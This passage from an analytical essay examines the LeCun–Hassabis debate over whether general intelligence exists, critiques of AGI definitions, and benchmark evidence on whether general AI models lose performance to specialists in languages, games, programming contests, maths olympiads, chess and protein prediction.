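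His current view of self-improvement is less well documented. In an older interview, excerpted in AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he questioned the intelligence explosion partly because the idea relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. An automatic summary of a more recent interview, on the website Summify, describes his company Ndea as pursuing recursive self-improvement and hoping to take people out of the loop. Such a summary is weak evidence, and even if it is accurate, he could work on self-improving software and still expect bottlenecks to prevent an intelligence explosion.

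### LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had objected to the term AGI for years. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". In December 2025 he said more bluntly on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves.

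LeCun gave the example of chess, which he said people play terribly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to explore many possible continuations. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. Hassabis conceded that, because of the NFL theorem, any practical and finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

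Hassabis also used the chess example to support his own view. He found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. World-class players fall short of perfect play because their memory and time are limited.

Chess is weak evidence for either man. Humans play poorly by a machine's standards, which shows that human skill at chess has a low ceiling, but people could still be able to learn a great many things moderately well. People also invented chess for their own amusement, so it suits human minds. The 747 is a better example, because the physics of flight wasn't designed to suit human minds. But building it took a large organisation and generations of accumulated knowledge, so it shows more about how broad human intelligence is when people work together than about a single brain.

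Part of the dispute is only about words. LeCun has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. In the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one reader says that such a machine would meet most people's definition of AGI. Another reader distinguishes being able to learn anything from being able to learn everything.

### Counting the functions a brain can represent

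LeCun's rejoinder to Hassabis was a count of functions. He had used it years before in an interview, excerpted in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, where he called it a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". Suppose that each of the million fibres in one optic nerve is either active or inactive. A visual task, such as deciding whether a face is present, is then a function that gives a yes or a no for every pattern of a million bits. The transcript puts the number of such functions at $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but that is the number of patterns. Each pattern can have either answer, so the number of functions is

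$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 2^{10^{301{,}030}}$$

LeCun's argument depends on this correction. A generous estimate gives the brain 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with 32 bits for the state of each. That is $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits, so the brain can be in at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ different states and can represent at most that many functions. This limit is vastly higher than the transcript's figure of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible functions, so with that figure the count would not support LeCun's claim. With the correct figure, he is right that the brain can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions.

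But every possible machine fails in the same way. A computer that stored one bit on each atom in the observable universe would have around $10^{80}$ bits and could represent at most $2^{10^{80}}$ functions, still a vanishingly small share of those possible. The count therefore doesn't distinguish people from chimpanzees, or either from a superintelligent machine.

Nearly all of the functions in the count have no pattern, so specifying one effectively requires a complete table of its answers, with about $10^{301{,}030}$ entries. Nobody could write down such a task, and nobody would want a machine to do it. LeCun says that people feel general because they can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension. Almost all of the functions in the count also describe tasks that no physical system could ever set.

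The count also includes answers for every possible pattern, though a person encounters very few of them. Someone who sees ten images a second for 80 years sees about 25 billion. Storing a yes-or-no answer for each takes 25 billion bits, and the estimate above put the brain's capacity at more than 100,000 times that. By capacity alone, the brain could hold any yes-or-no labelling of everything its owner will ever see. Real brains can't learn most of those labellings, but that must be because of how they learn, which counting functions doesn't show.

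In the same interview, LeCun imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently scrambles the order of the fibres. He is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex has mostly local connections and signals from neighbouring points on the retina would reach distant parts of it.

The scrambled world is almost as orderly as the normal one, because specifying one of the $10^6!$ possible arrangements of a million fibres takes only about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. A more flexible learner could work out the arrangement, because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. If LeCun is right about the child, this is a real case of specialisation to our world, and a machine could do better. But he offers no experiment, and Goldblum and colleagues' computer-vision networks succeeded on images whose neighbouring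 pixels were unrelated, which is a reason for some caution. An adult scientist with access to the signals could also work out the arrangement and build a device to reverse it, even if no visual cortex could.

LeCun's last example is a gas. People can describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, but these are a tiny part of the information about its molecules, and physicists call the rest entropy. He thinks it very possible that the molecules move in strongly structured ways that people aren't wired to perceive. If so, a different kind of mind might exploit that structure. The claim that gases have such structure needs evidence from physics.

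### What a Turing machine can learn

Hassabis's reply also has a weakness, because the ability to run almost any program is not enough for general intelligence. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, with no limit on time or memory. Calling the brain an approximate Turing machine means that it could run almost any program if it had enough of both. A basic home computer could do the same, but nobody regards that as general intelligence, which also requires finding the right program.

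If the function to be learned has no pattern, "enough data" means the entire table of answers. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, the table has about a billion entries, and a learner that sees one each second needs 34 years to see them all. With 40 inputs, it needs about 35,000 years. Every one of LeCun's functions is computable because a big enough table can represent it, so Hassabis's claim covers exactly the functions that LeCun counts. The two men disagree only about whether it is sensible to assume unlimited time and memory.

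Legg's 2006 proof shows that no fixed learning program can learn every computable infinite sequence, even with unlimited resources, although a universal Turing machine can run every program. Hassabis may have meant only that the right training could make the architecture compute anything. That claim concerns what a system can represent and leaves open how quickly it can learn.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny having confused general with universal intelligence, since they think people have neither. They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete, and add that with finite time, memory and attention it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems anyway. The point about finite resources is a good answer to Hassabis, but the fraction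 is again a share of all possible functions. They don't estimate how many useful and learnable tasks lie outside the human range, which is what matters for AI.

### Must a definition of AGI be impossible or inconsistent?

In the 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise existing definitions of AGI. They require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They argue that a definition covering everything computable isn't feasible, because of the NFL theorem, and that one covering only some tasks, such as those people can do, contradicts itself because it isn't truly general. They apply these tests to definitions by OpenAI, Hassabis, Chollet, Legg and Hutter, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues.

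| Definition by | What the system must do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | Not consistent |
| Hassabis | Do nearly any cognitive task that people can | Not consistent |
| Chollet | Acquire skills efficiently over a scope of tasks | Not consistent |
| Morris and colleagues | Do a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible |
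| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible |
| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not consistent in one entry, not assessable in another |

They list OpenAI's definition twice, once under Morris's name, and fault it for a different reason each time. They do say that some definitions fail in several ways and that they mention only one failure for each.

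The charge of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "universal", which it rarely means in ordinary usage. A general hospital, for example, treats a wide range of illnesses but doesn't treat animals. Chollet writes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but he is only stating the limits of that generality. None of the four definitions they call inconsistent requires success on all problems.

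They anticipate the objection that this is only a quarrel about words, and answer that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. People who think humans are fully general may aim only to imitate humans, and so neglect useful tasks that humans can't do. This is a sensible warning about goals, but it doesn't make a definition based on human abilities incoherent.

The charge of infeasibility is also doubtful. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem for the claim that no single algorithm works best on every problem. This is true, but a system can be very good at a wide range of tasks without being the best at any of them. The definition by Morris and colleagues requires only human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, which humanity as a whole already achieves with finite resources.

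Their second argument is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This holds if every task gets an equal share, but Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight, and the weights add up to a finite total. Some finite list of environments therefore carries 99 percent of the weight, so an agent that failed completely everywhere else would lose at most 1 percent of the total. An agent could also spend half its energy on the first environment, a quarter on the second and so on, without running out.

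That doesn't make a nearly perfect score achievable. The list may be astronomically long, no general method can calculate it, and in some simple worlds an early mistake is permanent. But Legg and Hutter's definition gives every agent a score and doesn't require a perfect one, so limited resources can keep an agent's score low without making the definition infeasible. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger objection on their third test, because Legg and Hutter admit that turning the measure into a usable test is difficult in practice.

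Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They see Chollet's definition as the closest to theirs, but object to his use of the word "general" and to his human benchmark.

This goal is more ambitious than most of the ones they reject. They believe it is still feasible because it requires the ability to learn tasks rather than to do them immediately. But one version of the theorem is about learning, so this requirement doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem doesn't apply to their goal because the goal is restricted to useful tasks, and the same restriction keeps it from applying to the definitions based on human abilities. They also don't define "utility", so it is unclear which tasks count when measuring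 the speed of learning.

The change of name makes no difference to the argument for an intelligence explosion, because designing AI is one of the tasks that people can do. The paper's further claim that specialised systems will outperform broad ones doesn't depend on how anyone defines AGI.

### Later uses of the word

LeCun hopes for systems with a wider range. In a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss highly specialised AI models for proteins and the hope that future models will be "more generic" and make wider sets of predictions. This hope is consistent with LeCun's objection to the word "general", because a model can become broader without becoming universal.

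Legg, by contrast, has moved from the most demanding definition to a modest one. According to The Decoder, he said in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. The universal ideal still has defenders. In Nautilus' June 2026 interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, the researcher Hector Zenil described superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible. He wanted a test that doesn't take human intelligence as its model, and he said there are no clear boundaries between AGI and superintelligence. By Legg's 2006 result, no computable predictor can be flawless in this sense, so such a test can compare systems, but no system will fully pass it.

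Companies have also kept the term. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said in November that AGI remained the company's guiding ambition (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said that the company's models increasingly help develop their successors, and that people would continue to oversee the process because of concerns about losing control.

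## Whether generality costs performance, 2017–2026

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to general AI for a reason that doesn't depend on the meaning of "general". They expect a system that does many things to perform worse than systems that each do one. This is much weaker than the claim that general intelligence can't exist, and in some form it is probably true. It is a claim about limited resources, although people often cite the NFL theorem for it.

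### Orcas, insects and laundry

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the biological version of the argument in *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (2017). Hoel accepts the theorem but prefers not to rely on it, because it covers all possible problems regardless of how likely they are. He proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, learning and engineering, which holds that making a system better at one thing makes it worse at another. He imagines a superorganism that outdoes every living thing in its own environment, tolerating more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunting better than a pack of orcas. He argues that such a creature can be defined but not built, and he thinks the same is true of superintelligence. In his view, even a mind that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists that had given up some abilities to improve others.

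The superorganism is a good argument against a machine that is the best possible at everything, but a poor one against a machine that is better than people at everything people do. A modern car is faster and safer than a car from 1920 and uses less fuel, although engineers still have to trade speed against fuel economy. Trade-offs prevent improvement in every respect only when a design is already close to the limit of what is possible. One of Hoel's readers similarly noted that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

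*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Hoel, argues that human brains are far from that limit. Many of their constraints are biological, such as the width of the birth canal, the need to shed heat, and the tendency of very small neurons to fire at random. The post adds that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which seems to contradict the idea that abilities compete. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some brains may work better overall while each still faces trade-offs. Similarly, rich families spend more than poor ones on both housing and food, but every family has to divide its budget between them.

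Hoel later added a note to his essay saying that he still considers true superintelligence impossible. He grants in the note that single systems now do well at multiple tasks without switching between separate modules, and he expects human-level general AI in his lifetime.

In their 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads itself over many. They cite ecologists who describe generalist species as having traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They add that markets eliminate firms that fall below the required standard and will also eliminate AI models that are too expensive or inaccurate. They conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

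But nature and markets also contain successful generalists. Rats live almost everywhere people do, and supermarkets have taken most of the trade of butchers and greengrocers without selling better meat. Selection often favours whatever does well enough with few resources, so we can't tell from these analogies which kind of AI will win.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle it

The NFL theorems ignore memory and computing time, so they can't show that breadth uses up either.

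The No Free Lunch theorems also don't imply that a generalist must do worse than specialists on the tasks people care about. If only the sequences 000 and 111 ever come up, a predictor that repeats the previous digit is right on both. It does as well on 000 as a specialist that always predicts 0, and as well on 111 as one that always predicts 1.

A cost can appear once resources are limited, and its size depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose that reaching a certain standard at one task takes one unit of effort, and that a share $s$ of this effort is the same for all $K$ tasks. Separate specialists need $K$ units between them. A general system does the common part only once, so it needs

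$$s + K(1-s)$$

With ten tasks and $s = 0.9$, that is 1.9 units. Someone who needs only one of the tasks is better off building a specialist, which takes about half as much effort. But if ten customers who each need a different task pool their ten units, they can put about 5.3 times as much effort ($10/1.9$) into each task as they could separately. Pooling has no advantage if the tasks have nothing in common.

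This simple model leaves out two opposing effects. Training on one task can worsen performance on another, which researchers call negative transfer. This happens when tasks compete for a network's capacity or push its parameters in conflicting directions, and Goldfeder and colleagues rely on this effect. Training on one task can also improve performance on another, especially when examples of the second are scarce.

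The cleanest test of whether generality reduces performance is to train two networks of the same kind on the same budget, one for a single kind of task and the other for many. The evidence favors a reduction if the broad network does worse at that single kind of task and stays behind as both networks grow, and counts against one if the gap closes or reverses. When a new general system beats an old specialist, the general one has usually had more resources, so the result is weak evidence about whether generality itself reduces performance. It does help show which kind of system will be best at a given time.

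### One network for many languages, games and kinds of data

Three well-known experiments from 2020 to 2023 approximate this test. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Alexis Conneau and colleagues trained language models of a fixed size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, mainly for languages with little training text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8 percent with 7 languages and 67.7 percent with 100. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality.

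The curse of multilinguality depended on the size of the network. With a network a quarter wider, a model of 30 languages did as well as the original model of 7. An even wider model of 100 languages still lagged. The largest model, also trained on 100 languages, came within about a point of RoBERTa, a strong English-only model, on a set of English tests. So adding languages lowered performance at a fixed size, but a larger network could recover most of the loss.

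DeepMind's Gato, which Richards cited as evidence for specialisation, gave mixed results. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Scott Reed and colleagues reported training a single network of 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable settings) on 604 tasks, including video games, robot control, conversation and captioning pictures. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. A network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, did so on 44. This is strong evidence that breadth reduced performance at that size.

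They also tested how well earlier training prepared a network for four tasks it hadn't seen.

| New task | Most useful earlier training | Effect of training only on pictures and text |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | All kinds of data | None |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All kinds of data, by a small margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Other tasks in the same maze world | Helpful |
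| Boxing on Atari | None | Harmful |

Richards was right that transfer was unreliable. But on the first two tasks, adding data from unrelated fields worked better than using only data from the same field, which one would not expect from Hoel's principle. The results depended on what the tasks had in common. Pictures helped in the maze, probably because its images look fairly natural, and nothing helped with boxing, whose screen looks like little else in the data.

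In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues measured how the cost changes with scale. They ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, such as text, speech, images, code and molecules, and networks of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They described the prediction error of a network trained on two kinds of data, $i$ and $j$, with a formula:

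$$L_{ij} = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{D^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

Here $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the errors of networks trained on one kind alone, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of data. $C_{ij}$ is the most that training on both kinds can lower the error. The last two terms measure how much the two kinds interfere with each other, and both shrink as the network and its data grow. If $C_{ij}$ is greater than zero, training on both kinds together therefore beats training on each alone once the network and its data are large enough.

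For speech and text, the formula put this point at roughly 28 billion parameters and 45 billion units of data. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a network with 30 billion parameters, and it clearly outperformed the corresponding single-purpose networks. This is evidence against a permanent performance loss from breadth for that pair. Other pairs may differ, because $C_{ij}$ varies with how much the two kinds of data share. A lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee more skill at a particular job.

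### Programming contests

Researchers can use contests to compare whole systems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested o1-ioi, a specialised system that the company had built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. To build it, engineers gave the general reasoning model o1 further training on programming problems. They also wrote a procedure that split each problem into its subtasks, generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped the programs by behaviour, and picked 50 to submit.

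It was compared with o3, OpenAI's next general model. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs, and the engineers simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The table also gives ratings (higher is better) from simulated contests on the website Codeforces.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi (specialised) | 2214 | 213 |
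| o3 (general) | 2724 | 395.64 |

Only o3 passed the threshold for a gold medal, about 360 points. It had also developed on its own part of the strategy that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi. On hard problems, it often wrote a slow but reliable program to check the answers of its fast one.

OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, so o3's win doesn't show that a model can be general without losing performance. The first two rows instead show that specialising a given model helps a lot, though o1-ioi also had more training in total than o1. The advantage was short-lived, as o3, the next general model, beat o1-ioi by about as many rating points as o1-ioi had beaten o1.

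General models kept improving. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computing power. OpenAI has said that it didn't train its recent contest systems for particular competitions.

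The strongest recent evidence for specialised models comes from the chip company NVIDIA. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) specialised two of the company's general models, Nano and Ultra, by training them on worked solutions to programming problems, and also trained Nano by trial and error. The table shows the share of points each model won on the IOI 2025 problems with a single attempt.

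| Model | Before specialisation | After specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (30 billion parameters) | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Ultra (550 billion parameters) | 45.5% | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (general model, for comparison) | 66.0% | – |

The specialised Nano did slightly better than the general Ultra, which is 18 times its size, on one set of contest problems and came within three percentage points of it on two others. This is good evidence that a specialist can match a much bigger generalist. But Ficek and colleagues tested the models only on programming contests, so the results don't show whether the extra skill came at the expense of other skills.

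GLM-5.2 also generated the worked solutions that the best version of Ultra was trained on. In a single attempt, the specialist still did worse than the generalist. It did better with many attempts. During the IOI in August 2026, Ultra worked under the human contestants' time limit and used feedback on its submissions to improve later ones. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it.

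By October, general models had done better still on the same problems. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a public leaderboard, tested models in an ordinary coding program without internet access. They could test their own code, but they got no feedback from the judges and submitted only one solution per problem. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved all 18 problems from the last three years. Astra can't have memorised the 2026 problems, since that contest took place after its training data ended.

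Specialisation doesn't seem to have saved money either. NVIDIA used up to 760 processors at once during the ten-hour contest, which is at most about 1,270 processor-hours per problem. Vals AI paid $6.50 per problem for Astra. Astra was therefore the less expensive option for a contestant, but that price may differ from what it cost OpenAI to run, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra cost to train, so we can't tell which system made better use of its resources.

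### Mathematics olympiads

Results in mathematics were similar. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind (2024) entered two dedicated systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. A year later, Google and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, using what *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (The Express Tribune, 2025) describes as general-purpose reasoning models.

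Google's model had broad abilities, but the term "general-purpose" needs qualification because the company had also prepared the model for the exam. Google said in its announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that it gave the model a collection of high-quality solutions and some hints on how to approach IMO problems.

In 2026 the International Mathematical Olympiad no longer separated general systems from dedicated ones. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (owner of the social network RedNote) announced perfect scores under official grading. HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026) adds that the American investor Deedy Das tried the problems on general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI and on a dedicated system from the start-up Axiom. He reported 42 points for each. His scores are less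 trustworthy than the officially graded ones because, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading.

Axiom's system looked stronger than general systems on the December 2025 Putnam exam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all 12 problems. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a summary on a software vendor's website, gives it 120 points and the best ordinary language model 103. But Axiom's system finished only eight problems within the exam time, which would have earned 80 points at ten points each.

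The specialist system's clearest advantage is that it writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so a user doesn't have to trust the system or find an expert to read the proof. That guarantee can make a specialist worth having even when a general model scores just as well.

### Chess and proteins

In chess, specialists have a much larger lead. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general language models, which o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, guessed that o3 played at about 1,200 Elo. The best dedicated engines are rated above 3,500, which would make the odds more than 100,000 to 1 in their favour. Current general models are probably better than o3, but they would have to improve enormously to compete with the engines.

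Chess engines such as Stockfish examine millions of positions a second, using a small network built to evaluate them. A language model that works through moves in words is far slower. The engines' lead over language models therefore comes from how much fast, exact search helps in chess, and few jobs benefit so much from one narrow operation.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is protein structure prediction. AlphaFold succeeded with training and a network design made for that task, and dedicated networks like it still lead the field. They note that this is compatible with the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. They argue that designers may need to know less and less about proteins, but a system will still benefit from concentrating on them.

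The history of AlphaFold also offers some support for generality. AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they combine with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. It was more accurate than many tools that handle only one of those combinations. All of these molecules obey the same chemistry, so a broader model had more to learn from. A specialist can therefore benefit from being broader, and the argument from finite energy does not establish how narrow a system should be.

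### General systems that use specialists

Most of the comparisons so far set a general system against a specialist, but in practice the general system can often use the specialist. A language model with access to Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish, apart from a short delay. Byrnes expected a general AI to download AlphaFold or, if it couldn't, to invent something like it.

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system that both folds laundry and predicts protein structures will do worse on proteins than a specialist system "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a dedicated part of itself. Many large language models already work roughly this way. NVIDIA's Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time, which a routing mechanism selects. In Goldfeder and colleagues' view, developers who use such designs are admitting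 that specialisation works better.

This is a reasonable description of how a broad system can succeed, but it makes the original claim much harder to test. The claim is confirmed if a general system loses to a specialist, yet a win can be explained by saying that the system has specialised internally. To be testable, the claim has to be about the whole system a user gets, including its parts and tools. If the claim is read that way, the result in speech and text counts against it, and Gato's result on Atari supports it.

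Specialised systems also depended on general models. NVIDIA's specialist learned from GLM-5.2, and Axiom's prover started from models that had already learned from broad data. In Ficek and colleagues' comparison, a strong general starting point helped more than extra specialised training. After one pass through about 478,000 worked solutions, Ultra did better on all three sets of contest problems than Nano did after three passes through 1.2 million and its additional practice.

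Separate specialist systems remain useful mostly for work that is narrow, frequent and sensitive to cost or delay. A mail company that sorts billions of messages a day would not use a model that costs even a cent per message, because a tiny spam filter does nearly as well for almost nothing. A general model could train that filter once, and the filter would then do the sorting.
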